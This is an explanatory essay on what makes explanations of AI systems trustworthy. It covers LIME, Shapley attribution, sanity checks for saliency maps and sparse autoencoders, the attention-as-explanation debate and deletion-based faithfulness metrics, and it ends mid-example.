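# What makes an explanation of an AI system trustworthy

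## What explanations of AI systems are for, and what trusting them requires

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why AI systems produce the outputs they do. These explanations can take many forms: a heat map laid over a photograph, a list of reasons in a letter from a bank, a sentence, or a diagram of a network's internal parts. Engineers use explanations to find faults, regulators use them to check decisions, and people affected by a decision use them to judge whether to accept it. An explanation can satisfy all of these people even if it is wrong about the system.

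In one of the field's best-known experiments, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

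They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken one husky on snow for a wolf and one wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world. The researchers then showed them the same pictures with explanations marking the patches of each image that had counted most towards the answer. After seeing the explanations, 3 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

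The explanations came from LIME, a method that the same paper introduced. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum *g* to the results by making this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here *f(z)* is the classifier's output on an altered copy *z*, *z′* records which patches that copy kept, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of patches keeps *g* short enough to read. The patches with the largest positive weights in *g* are the explanation.

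The experiment was small, and the same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures again. Still, the explanation made people trust the classifier less, which was appropriate because the classifier was bad.

### Models and the accounts people give of them

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. Nobody programs the resulting rule. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, for example, used snow because snow happened to separate the 20 photographs. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, the calculation passes through a series of layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents the network's internal state at one layer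 while it processes an input. Anyone who has the model can print out all its parameters and activations, but no one can follow them all. A complete description of the model would be the most faithful explanation possible, but it would be too complex to understand (Schuster and Boge, 2025, *How can we trust opaque systems?*), so every usable explanation leaves something out.

Most explanations take one of four forms. *Feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its importance to the output, as LIME does with patches of a photograph. A *counterfactual* states what the output would have been if something had been different, for instance that a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant's income had been slightly higher. Language models can write explanations of their own answers. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers describe what a network's internal parts do.

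Two further distinctions apply to all these forms. A local explanation covers a single output, while a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A post-hoc explanation is produced after the fact by a separate method, while a built-in one is the model's own structure, as with a decision tree small enough to read from top to bottom. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer built-in explanations where feasible, but add that no one knows how to design large language models that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

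The same paper surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could give more than one goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, 20 to enhance trust, and 18 to debug a model, while 3 mentioned compliance with regulations. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either never evaluated whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. The sample is small and probably overrepresents people who like these tools, but it suggests that many users want explanations to increase trust without knowing how to tell whether the explanations are trustworthy.

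### Convincing explanations and warranted trust

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to its readers. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it represents how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should evaluate the two separately, and that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation short of the whole model loses information.

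*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) gives a formal definition of trust based on contracts. A person trusts an AI model when they believe it will keep to some contract and accept the risk that it will not. The contract might be that the model diagnoses correctly, or that it does not discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that secretly making the model worse would reduce the trust.

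Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good-looking interfaces, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If a user's trust rests on the interface, damaging the model would not change that trust. An experiment can apply this definition by measuring people's trust, degrading or improving the model, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

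A convincing but false explanation can lead people to trust a model regardless of how it works. Suppose a program had accompanied each of the classifier's answers with a fluent paragraph about muzzles and ears, whatever the classifier was doing. Students would have had good reason to trust a classifier that used those features, but they would have read the same paragraph if it had used snow. In *How do I fool you?*, a study of bail decisions, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found that experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a classifier that used race and gender if they saw a misleading explanation that left those features out.

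Warranted trust is a weaker standard than it may appear. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, observe that trust can be caused by a system's trustworthiness and still be the wrong amount. A doctor's confidence could fall each time a system got worse and still be far too high throughout. Unwarranted trust can also be harmless, as when someone trusts a good model because of its attractive interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore distinguishes "appropriate" trust from warranted trust.

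Explanation is also only one source of warranted trust. Jacovi and Miller compare a doctor who cites respectable studies with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Patients may have good grounds to trust either. Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability adds nothing to a user's justified trust in a system, though it may help the public trust the user and system as a pair. They treat trust as a willingness to rely on something with little or no monitoring. Even if they are right, explanations can serve other purposes, such as finding the fault in the wolf classifier.

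### Explanation as a guide to what would change

The test for warranted trust is what would happen to the trust if the model were different. The philosopher James Woodward based a theory of explanation on questions of this kind, and his 2003 book *Making Things Happen* is its standard statement. On this interventionist account, an explanation must show both that an outcome was to be expected and how it would change if the conditions changed (Woodward 1997).

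On this account, *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* would change *E* or the probabilities of its values. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to *C* that can affect *E* only through *C*. A randomised experiment is a standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* retells an old puzzle that shows what this definition excludes. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. It is true that people who take the pills as directed are unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills do not explain why he didn't, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

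Causal generalisations also differ in the range of conditions under which they hold. Hooke's law, that a spring's pull is proportional to its extension, gives correct predictions when the spring is stretched a little but fails once it breaks. Explanations of AI models also have a limited range. LIME describes how the classifier behaves near one photograph, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important there may be unimportant for the model as a whole.

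AI models suit this way of thinking unusually well, because anyone with access can change one input, hold the others fixed, and run the model again. But we need to be clear about which causes we mean. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and sets aside causal relationships in the outside world. Snow made the classifier answer "wolf", even though snow does not make an animal a wolf.

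Critics of the interventionist account complain that it always favours the most detailed explanation, since describing a system at the lowest level lets us answer the most "what if" questions. Woodward disputes this, but the worry also arises in AI, where the most detailed explanation is the full list of parameters. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, responds by tying each explanation to the change its reader wants to make. Someone who wants different outputs for similar images needs to know which features matter, while someone who can change the training data needs to know how its labels are distributed. Yao also holds that researchers can assess an explanation's accuracy and the understanding it produces independently of each other.

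### Three requirements

An explanation that justifies trust has to meet some combination of three requirements:

- *Causal accuracy*: the factors that the explanation names are the ones that made the difference to the output. This is the strict reading of faithfulness.
- *Intervention support*: changing what the explanation names has the effect that the explanation implies. The change may be to an input, to an internal state of the model, or to a person's circumstances.
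- *Predictive reliability*: someone who has the explanation predicts the system's behaviour on new inputs better than someone who lacks it.

Researchers usually test predictive reliability through *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. User studies compare observers who have the explanation with observers who do not. A thought experiment by Jacovi and Miller shows why prediction is useful even when a model is poor. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right only half the time. If an explanation reveals that the errors fall mostly on one group of applicants, a loan officer can rely on the model for the others.

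Causal accuracy and intervention support are separate requirements, even though Woodward defines a cause as something whose alteration alters the effect. They differ because people rarely change one input at a time. Suppose that a lender's model uses both salary and years in the current job, and an explanation correctly gives low salary as the reason for a refusal. The applicant moves to a better-paid job, but the lender refuses again because the move has reset the years to zero. The explanation was accurate, but acting on it failed. Acting on an inaccurate explanation can also succeed. If a model uses only annual salary and the explanation cites monthly salary, the explanation is wrong about the model, but a pay rise still works because it raises both figures.

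### Two features that always agree

An explanation can also predict a system's answers without being causally accurate, usually because of correlation. In the 20 training photographs, snow and wolves always appeared together. The table compares the predictions of someone who believes the classifier recognises the animal itself with the answers of a classifier that relies only on snow.

| Photograph | Classifier's answer | Answer predicted from the animal |
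|---|---|---|
| Wolf, snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Husky, no snow | Husky | Husky |
| Husky, snow | Wolf | Husky |
| Wolf, no snow | Husky | Wolf |

As long as all photographs resemble the training set, only the cases in the first two rows occur, and the false explanation predicts perfectly. It fails when only one feature changes, as when a husky is on snow. The ten pictures the students saw included one husky on snow and one wolf without it. The false explanation would have predicted eight of those ten answers correctly, which a casual reader might take as decent support.

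Attribution methods can go wrong in the same way, as Janzing and colleagues show with a small calculation using Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one shifts the expected output, and averages these shifts over every possible order. In the example, *x₁* stands for snow and *x₂* for a wolf, and each equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data both features are 1 half the time and both are 0 the other half, so the average output is 1/2.

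For a photograph with both a wolf and snow, the conditional version of the method computes the expected output given everything that the revealed features imply about the hidden ones. If the wolf (*x₂*) is revealed first, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1, because a wolf in this data guarantees snow. If it is revealed second, it adds nothing. The wolf's average contribution is 1/4, and snow also gets 1/4, so the method gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses. The interventional version sets *x₂* directly and lets snow (*x₁*) vary as it normally would. The expected output then stays at 1/2, so the wolf gets 0 and snow gets the full 1/2.

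The effect appears in real data too. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict death within five years from the health records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but the conditional method still gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model did use. In a second test, on loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by importance with each method, then reset up to ten of them to the average value, one at a time in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the conditional one. An applicant who followed the conditional ranking would have spent effort on features the model ignored.

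Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite position. They object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, and can inflate the scores of highly correlated features as a result. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose. In their simulation of a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 than the interventional ranking did. This makes it more useful to a biologist who wants to find every informative gene, including those that a particular model did not use.

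The case for interventional scores is stronger when the claim is about why a model gave its output. A conditional score mixes facts about the model with facts about the data, and a reader cannot separate the two. The objection that interventional scores rely on impossible combinations of features has force when the features are correlated by definition or by a law of nature, but little when the correlation is an accident of the sample. For example, a husky on snow is a realistic input even if a dataset shows only wolves on snow.

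### True explanations that predict nothing

Causal accuracy does not guarantee that a reader can predict the system's output either. Suppose someone had told the students only that the bottom strip of each photograph decided the answer. This is true of a classifier that responds to snow on the ground, and repainting the strip could change its output. But the students would not know whether a light strip means "wolf" or "husky", so they could only guess how the classifier would label a new photograph. Heat maps have the same weakness, because they show which part of a picture mattered but not which property of that part. The students in the husky experiment had to work out for themselves that the property was snow, which was easy with ten pictures of animals outdoors but would be harder with ten X-rays.

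Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist has already found in a mammogram, but provides no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next. They conclude that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient, and that an explanation must also cover enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. A radiologist and an engineer looking for a bug will need different amounts of coverage.

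Testing whether an explanation meets these requirements is difficult, because for most models nobody has an independent record of the true reasons to compare it with. Schuster and Boge propose looking for agreement instead, so that an explanation gains support when several different methods produce it in comparable contexts. But they recognise that the methods may all agree and still be wrong. For example, two methods that both credit correlated features would agree about the wolf. Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to give consistent explanations across related cases before its agreement with others counts. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the difficulty by planting the flaw themselves. Other researchers have tested widely used methods in a similar way, by damaging a model in a known way and checking whether its explanations change.

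## Heat maps tested against untrained networks

A *saliency map* is a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's answer. LIME produces a coarse one by greying out patches of the picture, but most saliency methods use the network's internal calculations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several of these methods by destroying what a network had learned, and found that some of the maps hardly changed.

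### From gradients to heat maps

To a computer, a photograph is a list of numbers *x* that records the brightness of each pixel. A classifier turns the list into a score for each possible answer. If *S(x)* is the score for "bird", the simplest saliency map is the gradient of that score:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one pass, working back from the score through the layers to the pixels. The map shows pixels with large gradients in bright colours.

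Suppose a picture has only two pixels and the score is 3x₁ + x₂. The gradient is (3, 1), so the first pixel matters more. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. If x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 0.9, the products are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, while the product measures how much each pixel added to this score.

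Other variants try to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image) and produces broad blobs. Guided BackProp changes how gradients pass back through the network's ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. It sets negative gradients to zero at these units. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided BackProp map.

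### Randomising the weights and the labels

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs. They computed maps for pictures such as one of a junco, a small bird, then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the maps again. They worked back towards the input in 17 steps, until nothing the network had learned was left. In a separate run, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

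In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels of a set of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 8, and trained a new network until it reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. The network could do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

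The plain gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. With shuffled labels the Guided BackProp maps did change, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

The results for Integrated Gradients and for gradient times input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. When they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird after several steps of randomisation. When they kept that distinction, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified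 respond to random weights.

A random network's heat map can still resemble the input image, for simple reasons. In images of handwritten digits, the background pixels have the value zero, so gradient times input is zero there whatever the weights are, and the map still shows the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues also analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer, in which the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are switched on. Across a uniform area such as sky, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different units are on, so the gradient changes even if the filter's weights are random.

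Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird in a saliency map may conclude that the network relied on the bird, but an edge detector would have produced the same outline.

If a method fails the test by producing the same map when the learned weights are gone, nobody can use that map to find out what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. If someone reassigned the diagnoses at random, retrained the model and got the same explanations, those explanations could not have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses. Trust based on such a map is also unwarranted in the sense defined earlier, because making the model worse would not reduce that trust. The map may still reflect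 the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which randomisation does not change.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept this argument but think the original experiments were a poor test of it. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too. The two maps would then match because of the picture, regardless of which method produced them.

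They therefore designed tasks in which the right map for a trained network would differ from the map for a random one. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. Guided BackProp passed the test on these tasks. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. The plain gradient did equally well.

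These results show that Guided BackProp maps can depend on what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld judged this by looking at example maps, which is weak evidence in this field, but the contrast they describe is large. The original failure still matters for ordinary photographs of single objects, where Guided BackProp can produce nearly the same map for a trained and an untrained network. A user therefore cannot tell from the map that a network is broken.

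Passing the test may also mean little. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index, one of the measures used to compare maps. For matching patches of two maps *A* and *B*, it is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are random noise, the covariance and the second factor are both about zero. The index is then also about zero, as if the map had changed completely, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain their good scores.

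Binder and colleagues also tested the maps for intervention support. They blurred the regions of the picture that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided BackProp clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test.

Part of their explanation is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact. In one experiment they kept the lower layers of a network and randomised everything above layer 12. The new maps still marked faces and hats and ignored the surface of a lake. The lower layers barely responded to the lake, so the layers above could make little use of it, and a faithful map should ignore it both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one layer of such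 a network, its scores for the 1,000 possible answers remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should stay much the same. This defence is weaker when every layer is random, and Guided BackProp's maps hardly changed even then.

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, not to rank the methods that pass. In an extreme case, a ranking could favour a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels accordingly. Its maps would change completely with any change to the weights, yet they would contain no information about which pixels mattered.

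Researchers still use the test routinely, and sometimes conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in heat maps and finds that the maps change a great deal when the classifier's weights are random. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but not that they highlight the right regions.

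### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis still produces an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. One example is a heat map of a bird produced from a network with random weights.

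The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* random networks with the same architecture, and scores how well each explanation fits its network. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely produce such a good score. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The test therefore takes little enough compute to use on large models.

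The paper tries this on probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. One set of probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. These probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer passed the test when the baseline was 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can probably learn that "awful" is a bad sign even when the network is untrained. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers.

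These results show that guessing was the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network had learned. BERT's other layers may still contain the information. The choice of random network also matters. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the learned word representations and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers added anything. The paper calls removing dead salmons "a low bar", since an explanation can fit the trained network better than every random one while a rival explanation fits it equally well. This problem is greatest for explanations of a network's internal circuits.

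Random baselines have also raised doubts about *sparse autoencoders*, one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, stands for one concept. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, they show a language model the passages that activate each one and ask it to write a description. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to identify other text that activates the same latent.

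In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. For the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well on the randomised versions as on the trained one. The gap was wider for small models. As a control, the researchers gave the model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance.

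This failure differs from Guided BackProp's because the descriptions of the random models may well be true. Latents in the random models tended to respond to a single word or a few words at every depth. In the trained model, they became less tied to particular words in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. A description such as "responds to the word *river*" can be correct for a random network without revealing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score cannot show whether sparse autoencoders find more in trained models.

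Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of whether editing latents changes the model's behaviour as intended, so even an intervention test did not separate the two. Because parts of these autoencoders were still trained, the comparison is less stark than one with a purely random autoencoder.

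The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to see how many an autoencoder would find. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features.

### When several methods agree

Many practitioners check explanations by comparing methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on criminal-justice records, credit data, news articles and photographs. On photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so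 their pixel rankings were essentially unrelated. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, was 0.90 when they scored patches instead of pixels.

In a follow-up study, participants saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

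Disagreement does not always mean that a method is wrong. On the criminal-justice records, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen. When the score is a weighted sum, the gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights, while the other two return the weights multiplied by the pixel values. The methods in each pair agree because their formulas give the same result for such a score, so their agreement adds little evidence. The pairs disagree because they measure different things.

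When training a model, developers can also control how much explanation methods disagree about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows. If they train the model to make two methods agree, that agreement is no longer independent support for either method.

Schuster and Boge require each method to be consistent before its agreement with others counts. It must give similar explanations for similar models or cases, and distinct explanations for distinct ones. An edge detector meets the first condition, since similar pictures have similar edges, but fails the second because it draws the same outline of a picture for every model. They read Adebayo and colleagues' results as failures of the second condition. They also require the methods to have the same goal, which would rule out comparing the plain gradient with gradient times input. Their proposal is conceptual, and they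 leave open how strongly meeting the conditions correlates with being correct.

Schuster and Boge suggest measuring how different two models are by comparing their outputs, though they allow that finer measures may sometimes be necessary. The example of wolves and huskies shows a gap in this approach. If wolves and snow always appear together, a classifier that uses only the snow and one that uses only the animal give identical outputs, so they count as the same model. The conditional Shapley method treats them alike, as the conditions require, but it splits the credit equally between the snow and the animal, which is wrong for both classifiers. A method whose explanations never depend on the model cannot explain it, but dependence on the model is far from sufficient, even when several methods agree.

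## Highlighted words in text classifiers: separating convincing from accurate

A text classifier sorts passages into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Explanations of its answers usually highlight the words that supposedly mattered most. Highlighted words are easier to read than a heat map of pixels, but readers may accept them simply because they would have picked the same words. In 2019 this problem led to a dispute over *attention weights*, numbers that many language-processing networks compute while producing an answer.

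### The dispute over attention

The classifiers in the dispute used a recurrent network, which passes over a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers *h_t* for the word at each position *t*. An attention mechanism, which developers train together with the rest of the model, gives each position a weight *α_t*. The weights add up to 1, and the classifier bases its answer on the weighted sum

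h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T

If "dreadful" has a weight of 0.6, it is tempting to conclude that this word was the main reason for the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and other texts. They first checked whether attention ranked words in the same order as two other measures, the gradient and the change in output when they deleted each word. On a large set of film reviews, attention's rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both correlations were at most 0.14. Gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

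Jain and Wallace suspected the recurrent network was responsible. It can mix information from the whole text into every *h_t*, so a weight on the position of "dreadful" can also reflect other words in the text. When they used a simpler network that handles each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both sets of texts.

They then changed the weights directly, first by shuffling each text's weights at random 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held much of the weight. They also searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, which called a film a waste of time, the original weights emphasised "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output, so a heat map of those weights would have highlighted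 a different word. The records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words probably settled the diagnosis there, and moving weight away from them did change the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace overwrote them separately for each text. The film reviews averaged 179 words and the output was a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights could produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

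One test in "Attention is not not Explanation" trained models with all the attention weights fixed at the same value and compared their F1 scores with those of models that learned their weights. F1 measures classification quality and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. If a model does just as well without learned attention, its attention weights are unlikely to explain its predictions, so the paper excluded the news data from its later tests.

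In another test, they passed a trained model's weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word on its own. On the diabetes records, this classifier scored 0.753 with the trained model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. The trained model's weights evidently contained information about which words were useful.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first one's outputs while using very different attention weights. On film reviews, the two models' outputs differed by only 0.014 on average. These alternative weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. The simple classifier also did worse when guided by more strongly altered weights, scoring 0.700 with them and 0.905 with the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that anyone using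 it to find the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

Neither side's experiments settle whether a given heat map is causally accurate. The test with borrowed weights shows that attention picks out words informative about the task, but the original model may have relied on others. The second model does not discredit the first one's heat map, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways. Jain and Wallace's tests with altered weights show that the output often does not depend on the pattern in the heat map, but they do not show which words mattered, because each *h_t* can contain information from the whole text.

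Examining the effect of the words themselves is a more sensible way to find that out. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends this, arguing that researchers who want faithful scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them, such as gradients, instead of attention. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

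### Why human highlights are the wrong standard

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought the answer depended on whether people wanted plausible or faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote guidelines for testing faithfulness alone. They argued that people's opinions of an explanation cannot count as evidence that it is faithful, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

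Comparing an explanation with the words people marked as the right reasons does not show whether the explanation is accurate. People mark the words that should determine the answer, but the model may have used others, particularly when its answer is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative because it mentions a certain director. An accurate explanation would highlight the director's name and so would score badly against the words people marked.

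Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging an explanation by whether it helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the right answers more and make better decisions. But none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

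Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

- *The model assumption*: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method therefore fails if it explains two such models differently.
- *The prediction assumption*: a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method therefore fails if it explains such decisions differently.
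- *The linearity assumption*: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts that a heat map ranks highest should therefore change the answer.

In their view, Jain and Wallace's argument from altered weights relies on the prediction assumption, and most of Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply relies on the model assumption. All three assumptions can fail. For example, the wolf and snow classifiers violate the model assumption.

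Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful, since a determined researcher can always find a case in which an explanation is wrong. They would rather grade how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. A method might be too inaccurate for answering questions but good enough for film reviews. They leave it to others to work out how to calculate the grades.

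### Keeping and deleting the highlighted words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, had already proposed two numerical measures based on deletion. Let *m(x)* be the probability that a classifier assigns to its chosen answer for a text *x*. Let *r* be the highlighted words and *x∖r* the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the highlighted words makes the classifier lose much of its confidence. A lower sufficiency score is better because it means the highlighted words alone produce almost as much confidence as the full text.

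The two measures can disagree about which highlight is better. Take the one-line review "A brilliant cast and never dull", and suppose that a classifier gives these probabilities that various versions of it are positive:

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| A brilliant cast and never dull | 0.95 |
| brilliant | 0.93 |
| A cast and never dull | 0.85 |
| never | 0.40 |
| A brilliant cast and dull | 0.45 |

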